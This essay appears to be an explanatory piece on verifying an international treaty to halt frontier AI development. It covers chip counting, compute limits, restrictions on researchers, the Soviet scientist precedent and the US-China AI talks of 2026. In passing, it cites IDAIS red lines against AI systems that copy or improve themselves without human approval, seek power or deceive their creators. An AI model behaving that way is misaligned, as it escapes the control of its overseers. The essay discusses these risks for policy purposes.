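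Researchers can't train a frontier model without a data centre. How much a secret project could achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose an agreement leaves a project with as many researchers as a frontier laboratory but only a hundredth of the compute. If researchers and compute have equal weights, the project's research output would be 2 per cent of the laboratory's if σ is 0.5, 10 per cent if σ is 1 and 30 per cent if σ is 2. The more easily talent can make up for missing chips, the less likely a treaty that controls only chips is to work.

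### What inspectors can count

Most proposals for verifying compliance with an AI treaty start with chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns to halt superintelligence, also start with hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

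The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100s together (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to do so at a monitored site. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one. People could keep using existing models, but inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check that their owners weren't training new ones.

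Counting existing chips is harder than tracking new ones. The highest figure in Cottier and Bye's range for the Horinger site is about four times the lowest. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for about 18,000 clusters of the largest size that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to search for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. They reject voluntary declarations because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

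Researchers are harder to monitor and control than large data centres. A large data centre stays in one place and uses so much power that satellites can detect its cooling equipment, while a researcher can move to another country in a week and needs only a laptop to write down a new training method. Governments can seal or destroy chips, but they can't remove a researcher's knowledge. They may not even know which researchers to monitor, since Zhao and Chen found missing and duplicate records in OpenAlex, a database of publications, even for scholars who publish in leading journals.

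### Why the MIRI draft also restricts research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. A fixed limit on compute would allow increasingly dangerous models, so the limit would have to fall at the same rate. The table shows how long two of the MIRI limits would take to become impractical at that rate and at two slower ones.

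| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip | Years until the 10²⁴ limit falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 6.8 | 11 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 29 | 48 |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. For chip monitoring to sustain it, governments would have to stop nearly all progress in methods, because halving the rate of progress would add only a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

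Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check, but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and would monitor those people through interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence work. Inspectors would accept only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the draft agreement allows, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

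Whether a treaty needs this part depends on whether new methods require a lot of compute. If most progress comes from innovations that help only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a limit on compute would also slow progress in methods. Barnett's list is evidence against this, because about half of its innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 without inspection.

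### Objections to policing researchers

Interviewing researchers would take few staff, since 25 interviewers doing four interviews a day each could see 20,000 people once a year. The problem is accuracy. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 are secretly doing banned research, and that interviews catch half of them but also raise suspicion about 1 per cent of the honest ones. The interviewers would have about 250 suspects, of whom about 200 would be innocent.

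The anxiety that the China Initiative caused among scientists of Chinese origin gives some idea of the harm to everyone else. A ban on research would go further by forbidding the work itself, including some safety research. For example, someone who studies how a model stores knowledge in order to detect deception may also learn how to train the next model more cheaply.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, they say, between one and ten people could end up in control of the most powerful technology in the world. To prevent abuse of the restrictions, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries. This is a reasonable answer for readers who already think superintelligence is close and likely to be disastrous.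 Others will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from an uncertain danger, and it is hard to see what compromise would satisfy them.

Most work on the strongest models happens in a few companies, which already record who runs which experiment. Just 16 companies made all the models on Artificial Analysis' chart, and inspecting them would be much easier than watching every university. But AI systems have taken over more of the research since the November 2025 draft, and interviews with researchers may reveal little if a model designed the experiments. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before models could automate AI development, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

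### What happened to Soviet weapons scientists

A research ban would put thousands of specialists out of their usual work, and anyone running a secret project would want to hire them. Western governments faced a similar problem in 1992, when the Russian state could no longer pay the people who had designed Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying these scientists for civilian research in 1994.

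Western grants to Russian scientists had fairly good results, as far as anyone could measure. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, not whether they emigrated to build a bomb. Those who won grants may also have differed from the others before they received them.

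Finding the right people was difficult even then. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that more than half of the scientists paid by a similar American programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The Moscow centre also depended on Russia's goodwill, and it moved to Kazakhstan after Russia announced its withdrawal in 2010.

The Soviet case differs from AI in several ways. Soviet weapons scientists were poor, so a modest grant made a difference, whereas the AI researchers a government would most want to keep busy are among the best-paid employees in the world. Many of the Soviet scientists worked in known institutes in closed cities. A physicist who moved abroad would also still need plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, although an AI researcher would similarly lack large clusters of chips as long as inspectors control them. Russia's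 government did not want its experts to leave, while a government that was cheating on an AI treaty would be the one hiring them.

Paying researchers to do other work is still the part most worth copying. Paying 20,000 researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $10 billion a year, a small sum compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. Many could move to safety research, which an agreement would need anyway. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after safety researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years.

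### Researchers who work with both sides

Governments could also use researchers who know colleagues in the other country as an informal channel, but few American and Chinese researchers have published together recently. WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3 per cent) in 2024. If two-author papers drew their authors at random from the Carnegie sample, about 28 per cent would have one author in each country. Researchers mostly write with people in their own laboratory, so the real share should be far lower than that, but collaboration between the two countries is still limited.

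Co-authorship counts also miss some of the people with the best contacts. A Tsinghua graduate at Stanford who speaks to former classmates every week adds nothing to WIRED's count unless they publish together. More broadly, 20 per cent of papers by China-based researchers had a foreign co-author in 2023, down from 27.4 per cent in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?* Chinese researchers now have many more potential partners at home, so the fall doesn't prove that they are avoiding foreigners.

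Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together a small group of senior Chinese and Western scientists in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai to discuss safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, who founded Tsinghua's Yao Class, took part in the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, according to IDAIS. The Beijing meeting proposed "red lines", including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, called for independent research into verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets conditional on following them.

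These statements bind no government, and the scientists who attend are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. The statements are still useful to negotiators because they settle some technical language in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) serves a similar purpose for research, with sections on measuring the risk of losing control of AI and on secure facilities for testing models. A country would be more willing to let foreigners test its models if the testers could not see the weights.

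China has its own safety researchers who could take part in this work. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before spring 2024, and found that 11 research groups had written a large share of them. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. A community that small could get to know its foreign counterparts quickly, but a few lost visas or a cancelled conference could also cut it off from them.

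NeurIPS came close to cutting off many Chinese researchers in March 2026. Its California-based foundation announced a rule that effectively barred papers from organisations under US sanctions, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Earlier rules had covered a narrower list of organisations. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science professionals, announced a boycott and accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. Baptista of Reuters reported on 27 March that the conference had reversed the rule soon after the boycott. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers.

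The damage continued after the rule ended. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in April, Chinese bodies withdrew travel funding for NeurIPS and some scientists refused to review papers for it. The Chinese association also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how they could become more competitive. These changes could distort the talent counts too. If Chinese researchers send fewer papers to NeurIPS, China's share will fall in the next count even if they all still work in the same laboratories.

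### Talks between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also help the US learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China would presumably learn the same about the US, and each side might have to reveal some of its own strengths in exchange.

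China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. A warning channel can reduce panic after an accident, but only if the government that had the accident chooses to use it.

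*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence that the governments have begun to discuss AI far more capable than people.

By November the agenda had become more specific. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

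The main result on AI was an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says no "major military operation" may start without a person. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither version limits how anyone trains a model, and Bessent described no way to check compliance.

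The United States has shown less interest in wider forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the country took part only at working level in a multilateral session on AI governance, where its representative stressed adoption and economic growth.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Disputes over chips may limit what they can agree on. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. Foreign inspectors can trace Nvidia's chips through factories and customers outside China, but they would need access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's.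 Export controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking could therefore make a treaty based on counting chips harder to enforce.
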